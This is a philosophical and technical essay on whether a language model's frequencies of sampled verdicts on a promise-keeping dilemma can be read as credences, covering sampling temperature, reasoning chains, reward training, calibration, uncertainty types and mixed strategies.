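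A mismatch between *p* and not-*p* is a less serious problem for the idea that a model has credences. Suppose the ratio is 0.74 for "breaking the promise is wrong" and 0.41 for "breaking the promise is not wrong". These add up to 1.15, which is possible because they come from separate prompts. The shares of two verdicts in a single experiment would have to add up to 1. But each proposition still has a single number, and the problem is only that the two numbers are inconsistent.

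Hofweber and colleagues treat the requirement that assent to not-*p* equal dissent from *p* as a norm of rationality, not as part of their definition of credence. People can have incoherent credences, and a definition that guaranteed coherence would rule this out. On this account, a model that violates the norm still has credences but is less rational for it.

Hofweber and colleagues justify the norm with an argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. It measures inaccuracy by the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. If breaking the promise is wrong, the credences 0.74 and 0.41 score 0.26² + 0.41², or about 0.236. If it isn't wrong, they score about 0.896. The coherent pair 0.665 and 0.335 is closer to the truth in both cases, scoring about 0.224 and 0.884. Joyce proved that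 for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the facts are. Hofweber and colleagues apply the argument only to models that aim at truth, and they think a model's training determines whether it does. A sum of 1.15 could also mean that the network handles the word "not" badly, and then it would be little evidence of what the model believes.

### Temperature and truncation

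All of these rules start from output probabilities, which themselves depend on the temperature, *T*. If *x*ₖ is the network's score for token *k*, the probability of that token is

*p*ₖ = exp(*x*ₖ / *T*) / Σᵢ exp(*x*ᵢ / *T*),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. When only two verdicts are possible, moving from a temperature of 1 to a temperature of *T* raises the odds between them to the power 1/*T*. In the promise case the odds of "wrong" are 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33. At *T* = 0.5 they are squared, which gives 5.44 and a share of about 0.84. At *T* = 2 we take the square root, which gives 1.53 and a share of about 0.60. As *T* approaches 0 the share approaches 1, and as *T* grows it approaches one half.

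Temperature can change which verdict is more probable when several tokens express the same verdict, though not when there are only two tokens, one for each verdict. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.30, "Sure" 0.25 and "No" 0.45, the affirmations lead by 0.55 to 0.45 at *T* = 1. At *T* = 0.5 their share falls to 0.43, and at *T* = 0 the model always answers "No", because "No" is the most probable single token. A researcher who sets the temperature to 0 to find the model's opinion could therefore get the verdict that is less probable at *T* = 1.

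Truncation can have even larger effects. Top-p sampling restricts the decoder to the smallest set of tokens whose joint probability exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.6 turns the earlier 70/30 split into 100/0. In the table above, the same threshold would keep "Yes" and "No" but exclude "Sure", lowering the normalised share of affirmations from 0.74 to 0.68. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, so with *k* = 1 there is no variation.

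Keeling and Street's sceptical argument builds on this. If a model has credences, they are presumably encoded in its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. The user chooses the temperature and truncation, which don't affect the weights. Since the distribution of answers depends on these choices, we can't treat it as a reliable sign of the model's credences without further argument.

The argument also applies to confidence that a model states as a number. A model asked how confident it is that Fincher directed *Fight Club* might write "99%" in one run and "95%" in the next, so even if it has a credence, chance determines whether a particular report is correct. Keeling and Street think it more plausible that many reports together, most of them between 93 and 97 per cent, would indicate a credence of about 95 per cent. But the distribution of these reports also changes with the temperature.

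### Is the training temperature special?

Keeling and Street consider the reply that *T* = 1 isn't an arbitrary temperature. Engineers typically train networks at that setting, using an algorithm that compares the output probabilities with the tokens that actually came next and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Other temperatures therefore distort the probabilities that training corrected. The same reasoning favours sampling without truncation, which leaves the learned distribution unchanged. Keeling and Street accept the point about distortion, but they still see no mechanism linking the resulting distribution to credences.

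*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) shows how easily output probabilities can be confused with beliefs. It calls a measure based on token probabilities "model belief" and the sampled answer "model choice", and compares them in a study of demand for Pampers nappies. With 1,000 runs at each temperature, the two measures had nearly identical averages at *T* = 1, although the sampled choices varied much more. (Above 1.8 the model began to produce nonsense.) Token probabilities are therefore a more efficient way to estimate average choices, but the agreement isn't evidence that either measure is a belief in the ordinary sense.

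*T* = 1 is special only because it matches the temperature used in training. Had engineers divided every score by 2 during training, the network could have learned scores twice as large, and *T* = 2 would have been the special setting. Using the training temperature recovers the probabilities the network learned to estimate, which in the initial training were those of the next token. Suppose a network correctly estimates that the next word in a certain kind of discussion about promises will be "Yes" with probability 0.7. That estimate could be correct whether the network itself was confident or doubtful about promises, or had no view of them at all.

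Post-training also changes a model's weights again for other purposes. *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that different phases of training and different uses of output probabilities can require conflicting distributions. It concludes that researchers should not treat token probabilities as the probabilities of events. On this view, sampling at the training temperature reproduces the trained distribution but does not establish which purpose that distribution serves.

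*Position* recommends that models write probabilities as part of their answers, and calls this the only theoretically sound method. The method needs no bridge principle, because the statement "I am 70 per cent confident that it is wrong" is already about the proposition. However, the number reported still depends on the temperature. If the network gives "60" a probability of 0.5, "70" a probability of 0.3 and "90" a probability of 0.2, the average report at *T* = 1 is 69 per cent, but at *T* = 0 the model reports 60 per cent every time.

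### The network, or the network and its decoder

Keeling and Street assume that a credence would belong to the network. On a dispositional theory this isn't obvious, because the network only produces scores, and a decoder is needed to turn them into text. If the relevant dispositions belong to the network and decoder together, changing the temperature might give the model new dispositions instead of hiding the ones it had.

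Philosophers distinguish masking a disposition from changing it. Thick padding masks a glass's fragility by keeping it from breaking when dropped, but heating the glass until it softens makes it no longer fragile. Sampling temperature resembles the padding in that it leaves the model's weights and scores untouched, and the 70/30 split returns when the user restores the old setting.

The network also has no direct access to the temperature setting, which the user passes to the software separately. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes asking Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its own sampling temperature. The model usually denied having one, and sometimes answered as if the question were about body temperature. These answers fit the idea that temperature is external to the network, but they are weak evidence for it, because people are just as unaware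 of the random noise in their own neurons, which is still part of them.

The other side has a better argument. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) observes, in a mathematical analysis of how models copy text, that a model at another temperature is equivalent to a model at *T* = 1 with a different level of confidence. An engineer could build the change into the network by halving all the numbers in its final layer, which halves the scores and so has exactly the same effect as setting *T* = 2. Nobody could distinguish the altered network at *T* = 1 from the original at *T* = 2 by what they write. If credences consist in dispositions to respond, both systems have the same credences, whether the division by 2 happens in the network or the decoder.

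Anyone who wants to keep credences inside the network therefore has to identify them by something other than the output. Keeling and Street discuss evidence that might help, which comes from probes. These are small separate networks trained to predict whether a statement is true from a language model's activations as it processes the statement, and they do better than chance. The software applies the temperature only after the network has computed these activations, so temperature doesn't affect a probe's result for a fixed text. But Keeling and Street note that a state can carry information about truth without being a belief. Desires would also carry such information if their strength happened to be correlated with the truth. It is also unclear whether the activations represent degrees of confidence.

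A dispositional theorist would look at how the rest of the model's behaviour changes with temperature. Suppose a model's verdicts shifted from 60/40 at *T* = 2 to 84/16 at *T* = 0.5, but at both temperatures it bought the bet on the promise at 60 cents and refused it at 80. Temperature would then have distorted one sign of a stable state. If its bets, stated confidence and willingness to ask for advice all shifted with the verdicts, it would be more natural to say that the state had changed. The results may well be mixed, with some dispositions hardly changing and others changing a lot, because lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 moves a response probability of 0.99 by less than 0.01 and one of 0.7 by 0.14.

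### Models that reason before they answer

So far the verdict has depended on a single token. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), an experiment on matching pennies, a game in which two players try to outguess each other, used models in both ways: with reasoning off, the model answers with one token, and with reasoning on, it first writes many tokens of reasoning. Keeling and Street give the rule for longer answers, which is to multiply the probability of each token given all the tokens before it. To get the probability of a verdict *v* for a prompt *x*, we add up these products over every chain of reasoning *r* that the model could write:

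*p*(*v* | *x*) = Σᵣ *p*(*r* | *x*) · *p*(*v* | *x*, *r*).

Suppose that 70 per cent of the chains focus on the dying friend, and the probability of "wrong" after these is 0.99. The other 30 per cent focus on the stranger, and the probability after these is 0.02. The overall probability of "wrong" is then 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.70. In nearly every run, the model's verdict already has a probability of at least 0.98 when the decoder draws it. About 94 per cent of the variance in the verdicts comes from which chain the model wrote, and the rest from the final draw.

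The last token can be this predictable because the reasoning has usually reached a conclusion already. After "so the promise matters more here, and breaking it would be wrong", almost any writer would give the verdict "wrong". The 0.99 measures how well the verdict fits the text before it. It would be just as high if the reasoning were bad, or if the model argued for the opposite conclusion in the next run, so reading it as 99 per cent confidence about the promise is a mistake.

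Chains of thought can vary between runs even when the network gives nearly all the probability to one token at each step. According to *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a model's ability to reproduce a sequence depends on the uncertainty at each token multiplied by the sequence's length. If a model had a one in a thousand chance of departing from a given chain at each token, it would reproduce a 1,000-token chain in about 37 per cent of runs. Many departures would not affect the argument, but some could introduce a new consideration and change the verdict.

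The simple relation between temperature and odds fails for such models. In the example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 for the verdict token alone would leave the share of "wrong" at 0.70, and raising it to 2 would reduce the share only to 0.67. Changing the temperature of the whole run might move the share in either direction, because it also changes which reasons come up. Suppose one opening has a probability of 0.3 and leads to the stranger, while seven others have a probability of 0.1 each and lead to the friend. At *T* = 0 the decoder always picks the opening that leads to the stranger, so the model would probably answer "not wrong" every time, although it answers "wrong" in most runs at *T* = 1.

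It is also unclear how to apply the Minimal Assent Connection here. If the reasoning counts as part of the answer, then as(*p*) is the total probability of all the chains that end in assent. Nobody can list these chains, since there are infinitely many ways of assenting in more than one token, as Keeling and Street note. The ratio has to be estimated by running the model and counting, which in the promise case means dividing 70 by 70 + 30. So if the runs took place at *T* = 1 without truncation, the rule makes 0.7 the best estimate of the model's credence by definition. If the reasoning counts as part of the question, the credence is 0.99 in some runs and 0.02 in others. The first reading describes the model before it has reasoned and the second describes it afterwards, and the rule doesn't specify which of them gives the model's degree of belief.

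### Which models still allow the tests

Outsiders can't run most of these tests on the leading commercial models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), users of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can't set the temperature or top-p threshold, and the interface returns no token probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user who tried several older models reported that GPT-5.1 still returned some token probabilities.

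Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, because some values produce an error. Users can't turn reasoning off, or get a verdict before it by writing the start of the model's answer themselves. For the previous version, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only temperature users may set. That may be the setting Keeling and Street consider free of distortion, but users can't compare it with any other.

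Google has gone further and ended support for all three settings, starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and including all later releases, such as Gemini 4 Argon, released in October (Google, 2026). For the first models under this rule, the interface accepts a temperature but ignores it, while later generations are to return an error. A researcher who tries temperatures from 0 to 2 on one of these first models, and finds the same 70/30 split each time, could wrongly conclude that the model's verdicts are stable across temperatures, because the temperature never changed.

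Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes an option that returns the log probabilities of the tokens the model chose. This would help little with a model that reasons before giving its verdict, because the verdict's log probability depends on the one chain of reasoning that came before it. To estimate the probability of a verdict across different chains, a researcher has to run the model many times.

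Researchers who download a model's weights can run their own decoder, set any temperature and read every score. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses such open models as well as commercial ones, which run at a hidden temperature. It measures how far a model's stated belief shifts when the prompt adds actions and payoffs to the same evidence. Random sampling alone would produce some shift, so the experimenters estimate that noise by repeating the same prompts and then remove it. If the measured shift were 0.10 and the noise 0.06, the remaining shift would be √(0.10² − 0.06²), or 0.08. This correction is possible because each run states the belief as a number, and the differences between runs are only noise around it. In the promise case, each run gives only a verdict, so a degree of belief could be worked out only from the differences between runs.

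## Do the frequencies record the model's own doubt or disagreement in its training data?

Sampling at a temperature of 1 without truncation gives the shares of "wrong" and "not wrong" that training produced, so the meaning of a 0.7 share depends on what training rewarded. The first stage rewards a network for predicting text, and later stages reward it for answers that people or automatic checks prefer. Either kind of training can produce a 70/30 split in a network that has no doubts about promises.

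### Why predicting text rewards matching frequencies

The first stage of training penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the network gave "wrong" a probability of 0.99 and "not wrong" a probability of 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 when the text continues with "wrong" and 4.61 when it continues with "not wrong".

Suppose that 70 per cent of the texts that reach a certain point in a discussion of promises continue with "wrong", and the rest with "not wrong". A network that gives "wrong" a probability of *q* has an average penalty of

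*L*(*q*) = −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

The slope of this function is −0.7/*q* + 0.3/(1 − *q*), which is zero only when *q* is 0.7. The average penalty is 0.61 there, compared with 0.69 at *q* = 0.5 and 1.39 at *q* = 0.99, so the network minimizes it by matching the frequency in the text. If the penalty had only counted mistaken guesses, the network would have learned to guess "wrong" every time, which is right in 70 per cent of cases. Guessing "wrong" 70 per cent of the time is right in only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 per cent.

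So the network's 0.7 may be a correct estimate that, among all the texts it can't distinguish from the one it is continuing, 70 per cent continue with "wrong". Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, give the example of a well-calibrated predictor that puts the chance of heads at 50 per cent. The predictor may have identified the coin as fair, or it may be unable to distinguish coins with opposite biases. In the same way, the 0.7 could average over groups of writers with firm, opposing views.

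On factual questions, however, matching text can produce something that works like confidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose that on the questions where a network gives its most common answer 70 per cent of the time, that answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. The network could reduce its training penalty by making every wording of that answer slightly less probable on those questions. They prove that a network is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains, and they conjecture that training finds the improvements that are easy to learn. To make this one, the network needs some estimate of which answer it will give before it writes the first word.

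More than 650 experiments tested the idea, sampling 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1. Models trained only to predict the next token were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models were often overconfident. Reasoning before answering also worsened calibration in mathematics, sometimes by making models underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but often only a weak plurality of the runs produced it.

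These results are good evidence that answer frequencies can track a network's ignorance. Writers who mention a film's director nearly all name the same person, so if the network's answers are split over the director, it usually hasn't learned what writers say. But a split over the promise may mean that it has correctly learned that writers differ. The logarithmic penalty produces both kinds of split, and calibration on trivia doesn't tell us which kind occurs in the promise case, where training scored the network only against what each writer wrote.

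### Do a text predictor's states aim at truth?

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a network trained only to predict text has no beliefs. If they are right, its 0.7 can't be a degree of belief. They grant that the network's internal states may represent the world, but belief is a special kind of representation because its standard of correctness is truth. Someone's false belief that she is the head chef at a French restaurant is defective even if it makes her more confident in the kitchen, whereas imagining the same thing isn't defective just because it is false.

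A text predictor's states are judged instead by how well they help to predict the next token. A simple but false picture of the world might predict the training text better than a true one, and a network that used the false picture would be doing what it was trained to do. For the same reason, Hofweber and colleagues deny that such a network ought to be consistent. Unlike people, who learn from a world without contradictions, it learns from writers who contradict one another. On this view, a text predictor whose verdicts split 70/30 has made no mistake, but it also has no opinion about the promise.

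Post-training can give a model's internal states the missing aim of truth. If raters reward truthful answers, training selects states partly because they contribute to truthfulness, and truth becomes part of what the states are for. A camera that feeds the network images might have the same effect, as might training texts that someone chose because they were true, but not texts that merely happened to be true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters reward what they believe to be true, so the connection to truth may not be close enough.

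This worry is more serious for moral questions. A rater can look up who directed *Fight Club*, but to assess an answer about the promise she has only her own moral views and the developer's guidelines, which may favour a balanced tone over a definite verdict. Post-training might therefore give a model beliefs about films but leave its moral verdicts as predictions of text, or turn them into whatever raters like to read.

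One could also question whether the target of training determines what a state is for. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) agree that next-token training puts no direct pressure on a network to represent the truth, but argue that networks come to represent the world anyway. They describe a network that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Probes of its activations could classify each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) similarly suggests that representing the truth, and using it to choose text, may help explain why language models succeed.

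Hofweber and colleagues can accept the Othello result, since they already grant that language models have representations. A better reply is that people have beliefs even though natural selection rewarded survival and reproduction, not true belief. If a state can acquire truth as its standard because being true usually helps an animal survive, a state could also acquire that standard because being true helps a network predict text. But this reply doesn't extend easily to morality. To predict what people write about promises, a network needs an accurate picture of their moral opinions, but it is much less clear that it needs a true picture of what is right.

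### What reward training does to the proportions

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe the standard form of reward training. Raters compare pairs of answers, and engineers fit a reward model, a second network whose scores predict which answer raters will prefer. The engineers then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the version it started from. Writing π(*y*) for the new probability of answer *y*, π₀(*y*) for its probability under the reference model and *r*(*y*) for its score, this training maximises

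Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) ln(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The number β sets the price of drifting. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum by differentiating with respect to each probability while keeping their sum at 1. The result is

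π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*) / β).

With only two verdicts, the training multiplies the old odds by the exponential of the reward gap divided by β. Suppose that the reference model is split 50/50 over the promise and "wrong" scores 0.1 higher than "not wrong":

| β | Odds multiplied by | New probability of "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.65 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 2.72 | 0.73 |
| 0.05 | 7.39 | 0.88 |

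The training text, the raters and their judgements are the same in every row. Engineers who wanted 70/30 would need a β of about 0.12, but they normally choose β for other reasons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the penalty a model can end up producing narrow, high-scoring answers that exploit errors in the reward model. We therefore can't infer the model's confidence from a share of 0.7 without knowing β, the rewards and the reference model.

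Like temperature, β sharpens or flattens the odds, but its effect ends up in the network's weights, so nobody can dismiss it as a setting that a user applied afterwards. A dispositional theorist might say that engineers who lower β create a more opinionated model, just as a certain upbringing can create a more opinionated person. Even so, the strength of the opinion wouldn't measure how well supported it was. Suppose the reward model scored each verdict by its probability of being correct, 0.7 for "wrong" and 0.3 for "not wrong". A model that started at 50/50 and was trained with a β of 0.1 would then output "wrong" 98 per cent of the time.

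The proportions needn't match the raters' opinions either. If 70 per cent of raters prefer "wrong", the standard reward model scores it higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. With a β of 1, a reference model split 50/50 would move to 70/30, but one that started at 80/20 would move to about 90/10. Xiao and colleagues trace this kind of distortion to the reference model, and they show that without any penalty, even a 51/49 preference among raters leads the model to give the majority answer every time. They propose a different penalty term that favours variety, whose optimum reproduces the reward model's preferences. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, this reduced its divergence from those preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. If a model trained this way split 70/30 over the promise, the split would by design record disagreement among raters.

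Disagreement among the original writers can survive reward training too. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that when two answers earn the same reward, the optimum preserves their relative probabilities, whatever β is. If the guidelines told raters to score both verdicts on the promise equally, a 70/30 split from the first stage would persist. But if the rewards differ even slightly, a low β makes the model give the higher-reward verdict practically always. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of that verdict by e¹⁰⁰.

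Training in practice may not reach the optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* says that PPO, a widely used algorithm, only approximately optimises this objective. For tasks on which answers either pass or fail, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that training will drift towards a single passing answer if β is small and the network can't represent the ideal distribution, which would include many passing answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward, which the penalty opposes but doesn't remove.

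Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model, Mistral-7B. The original and a version fine-tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a third version, further trained on preferences between answers, was significantly worse. So if a post-trained model answers "wrong" in all 100 runs, that is weak evidence that it is certain.

### Three distributions in one set of probabilities

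*Position* argues that different uses of output probabilities conflict. The full text, *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025), defines the three distributions involved. The completion distribution gives the share of texts that continue in each way. The response distribution gives the answers that would score best if someone asked the question. The event distribution gives the probabilities of the events the text is about.

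Their example is a biased coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Writers are more likely to report a toss that lands heads, so 70 per cent of reports say "heads". The completion distribution gives heads 0.7 and the event distribution gives it 0.6. Someone who wants to predict the next toss correctly as often as possible should always say "heads", so the response distribution gives it 1. A model can't match all three with one set of probabilities.

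In the promise case, the completion distribution would record how often writers condemn the breach, and the response distribution would put all the probability on the better verdict. A researcher who reads 0.7 as a credence wants something like the event distribution, the probability that breaking the promise is wrong. Next-token training aims at the completion distribution, while the question format and reward training push the model towards the response distribution. Wagner and Abend show that an agent's answers would match the event probabilities if the agent estimated those probabilities correctly and answered in proportion to them. An agent that only wants to be right wouldn't answer in proportion, so they regard the "overconfidence" of post-trained models as a category error by researchers, who expected two different distributions to coincide.

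The calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found before post-training shows that the distributions can be close when most of the relevant texts state the truth. The conflict matters more where writers disagree or leave things out. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a yellow banana is yellow. Similarly, people who find it obvious that one must keep a promise to a dying friend may seldom write about it, and the completion distribution would then understate how many people hold that view.

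Wagner and Abend also object to sampling answers in proportion to public opinion. They imagine a model that answers a question about the shape of the Earth with "round" 80 per cent of the time, "flat" 10 per cent and "not sure" 10 per cent, matching a survey of American adults. In one conversation in ten, it would assert that the Earth is flat without mentioning any other view. They would prefer the model to always answer that most people think the Earth is round, that the scientific evidence supports them, and that a minority disagrees. The promise case doesn't allow an answer like this because it offers only two options.

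Even from an accurate count of opinions, we couldn't work out how likely the majority is to be right. If 100 people judged the promise independently, and each had a 70 per cent chance of being right, a vote of 70 to 30 would make the majority verdict almost certain. If 70 of them had taken their view from one preacher and 30 from another, the vote would amount to little more than two opinions. Writers on morality read and imitate one another, so their opinions probably fall somewhere between these cases, but we can't work out where from the share alone.

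### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt that comes from missing knowledge and that better information or reasoning could reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is variation in the thing predicted that more knowledge of the same kind would not remove. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, on which a model could not predict heads with better than 50 per cent accuracy however much extra training data it had.

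A standard method separates the two by asking how far different networks that fit the training data would disagree. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the formula. If θ stands for a network's parameters, the total uncertainty about answer *y* to prompt *x* is

*H*(*y* | *x*) = E[*H*(*y* | *x*, θ)] + *I*(*y*; θ).

The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within each network, which counts as aleatoric. The second is the information that the choice of network gives about the answer, which counts as epistemic. Suppose ten networks fit the data equally well. If all ten give "wrong" a probability of 0.7, the total is 0.88 bits and all of it is aleatoric. If seven always output "wrong" and three always output "not wrong", the total is still 0.88 bits, but all of it is epistemic.

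Nobody can train a large language model hundreds of times, so researchers approximate this calculation. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* replaces the second term with a variance-based measure, because the original has no workable estimator at this scale. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) uses small draft models to estimate a large model's epistemic uncertainty. MIT News reported in March 2026 on a method that compares models from different companies and treats their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Combining that disagreement with a standard measure of aleatoric uncertainty gave the best indication of whether a model's confidence was trustworthy.

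These methods could mislead us about the promise. Models from different companies may disagree because their developers wanted them to behave differently, rather than because they lack knowledge. They may also agree because they learned from much the same text, whether or not they are right.

Johnson and colleagues take another approach, which requires special training. They train a network on pairs of independent answers to the same question, such as two people's labels for the same ambiguous image, and give it the first answer when it predicts the second. The first answer doesn't help if the network has already learned how answers are distributed. Their measure multiplies the probability of an answer by the amount that probability rises once the network is given the same answer from someone else. A network that has learned that 70 per cent of people condemn the breach would give "wrong"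 a probability of 0.7 both before and after, so it would score zero for that answer. Another network might assign a 70 per cent probability to everyone condemning the breach and 30 per cent to nobody condemning it. It would also start by giving "wrong" a probability of 0.7, but one "wrong" answer would raise that to 1, so it would score 0.7 × (1 − 0.7), or 0.21.

However, the test measures doubt about what people will say, and someone can know exactly what people will say about a promise without knowing who is right. Whether moral disagreement is epistemic or aleatoric therefore depends on the model's task. If the task is to predict the next writer's verdict, disagreement among writers is mostly but not wholly aleatoric, because a prompt that mentioned the writer's religion or country might make the verdict much easier to predict. If the task is to judge whether breaking the promise is wrong,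 the same disagreement is at most evidence, and the model's remaining doubt is epistemic if further reasoning or information could reduce it. If two people could agree on every fact and every argument and still differ about the promise, it is unclear whether either category fits.

Some researchers think the two categories fit language models poorly. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the division too crude. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) replaces it with ambiguity in the prompt, gaps in knowledge and randomness in decoding. These three categories are more useful for the promise case, which leaves open whether the stranger needs help with a suitcase or is bleeding to death. A model might assume the suitcase in 70 runs and the bleeding in 30, and give a sensible verdict each time. The split would then come from ambiguity in the prompt.

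### One unsure speaker or many certain ones

A model trained on text from millions of writers can continue a text in many voices, and the promise question doesn't specify one. Suppose each run simulates one speaker drawn at random from a population of 100, of whom 70 firmly believe that breaking the promise is wrong and 30 firmly believe it isn't. The frequency of "wrong" will be about 0.7, just as it will if every run simulates the same unsure speaker, who says "wrong" with probability 0.7.

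Repeating the question in fresh runs can't distinguish these cases. In either case, each run has a 0.7 probability of ending in "wrong", so two runs both end in "wrong" with probability 0.49 and both end in "not wrong" with probability 0.09, which means they agree 58 per cent of the time. More runs would only measure the 0.7 more precisely.

A second question in the same conversation can help, because the speaker should then stay the same. The researcher might ask about a promise to a dying neighbour, which each speaker would judge in the same way as the promise to the friend. Assume that an unsure speaker's two answers are separate random draws. The rates of agreement are then as follows:

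| Simulated speakers | Agreement between two fresh runs | Agreement within one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| One speaker who says "wrong" with probability 0.7 | 58% | 58% |
| 75 who say it with probability 0.9 and 25 with probability 0.1 | 58% | 82% |
| 70 who always say it and 30 who never do | 58% | 100% |

High agreement within conversations counts against a single speaker who wavers from one answer to the next. It fits both a model that simulates a population, with a different speaker in each run, and a model that forms a new, full judgement in each run and sticks to it. Questions on other topics might distinguish the two. People who are strict about promises may also tend to be strict about white lies, so a simulated speaker's verdict on the promise should predict their verdict on white lies. A judgement based on the dying friend's feelings would be less predictive of the verdict on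 white lies.

Models' tendency to repeat themselves seriously confounds the test. In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) estimate epistemic uncertainty by feeding a model's earlier responses back to it, and they find that iterative prompting can amplify the probability of an answer. Suppose that the single unsure speaker copies the previous answer in four cases out of seven and otherwise draws a new one. Two answers in one conversation will then agree 4/7 + (3/7 × 0.58) of the time, or 82 per cent, the same rate as for the mixed population in the middle row of the table.

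Low uncertainty later in the conversation doesn't remove the confound. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) reports that misleading information in the prompt led models to give wrong answers to questions they had previously got right, while their measured uncertainty stayed low. An earlier verdict in a conversation could have a similar effect on later answers.

Changing the wording helps rule out simple copying. The researcher can ask whether breaking the promise to the friend is wrong, then whether breaking the promise to the neighbour is acceptable. A committed speaker who says "yes" to the first question will say "no" to the second, while a model that merely repeats its last word will say "yes" again. A model could still copy the opinion instead of the word, so questions about white lies or apologising to the friend's family would be a stronger test.

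No such test can show that a speaker was already committed before the first verdict. If the model answers in one word without reasoning, only the text of the conversation carries over to the next question. If the experimenter had typed "wrong" as the model's answer herself, the network would have received the same text and given the same probabilities for everything that followed.

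## When is a random answer a mixed strategy or a choice between equals?

A model might split its verdicts 70/30 because it has a reason to vary them. It would then be using a mixed strategy, which is a plan that chooses among actions with fixed probabilities. On the standard theory of rational choice, an agent hardly ever has a reason to prefer a mixed strategy, and the known exceptions don't fit the promise case well.

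### Why a mixture never beats its best part

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.7 that breaking the promise is wrong, and a correct verdict earns one point. If it answers "wrong" with probability *q*, its expected score is

0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*.

The expected score rises linearly with *q*, the probability of answering "wrong", from 0.58 for a 70/30 mixture to 0.70 for always answering "wrong". An agent that wants the highest score therefore won't use probability matching, which means answering in proportion to its credence.

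Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, gives the general argument. Write *p*(*s*) for the agent's probability that the world is in state *s*, *U*(*a*, *s*) for the value of action *a* in that state, and δ(*a*) for the chance that the mixture gives to *a*. The mixture's expected utility is

Σₐ δ(*a*) Σₛ *p*(*s*) *U*(*a*, *s*),

which is an average of the expected utilities of the separate actions. An average can't exceed its largest member, so some single action is always at least as good as the mixture.

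The argument allows mixing when the options tie. Suppose that wrongly condemning the breach is 7/3 times as bad as wrongly excusing it, and that the agent has a credence of 0.7 that the breach was wrong. The expected penalty is then 0.3 × 7/3 = 0.7 for answering "wrong" and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for answering "not wrong". The agent may answer "wrong" 70% of the time, but it may just as well do so 10% of the time or always.

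Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, points out that anyone who strictly prefers a mixture will also want to toss the coin again after it lands, because she now has one of the plain options, which she likes less than the toss. She would also have preferred not to learn the result. This never happens under expected utility, because an agent only mixes options that she ranks equally.

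### Opponents, exploration and poor memory

The argument assumes that the agent's choice doesn't influence the state of the world. This fails if an opponent learns the agent's strategy before moving, as in rock-paper-scissors against someone who can see the probabilities the agent has chosen. The safest plan is then to play each move with probability one third. Some philosophers extend the point to opponents who merely predict well. In Death in Damascus, an oracle foresees whether a traveller will go to Aleppo or Damascus and sends Death to wait there. If the oracle can't foresee how a coin will land, the traveller can toss one to get an even chance of survival. Zollman replies that she would do just as well by being certain to go to Aleppo, provided the oracle couldn't foresee it, because she needs the oracle to be uncertain and her own uncertainty is only a side effect of tossing the coin.

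Randomising can also help a learner explore. A diner who always orders a dish she knows to be good may never discover a better one. An agent that could work out the likely results of every possible sequence of meals would have a best plan with no randomness, but nobody can do this calculation for most real problems. Icard accepts that when time runs out and the best option found so far involves randomising, an agent should take it. But in the promise case the model gets no feedback, so it can't learn anything by trying "not wrong".

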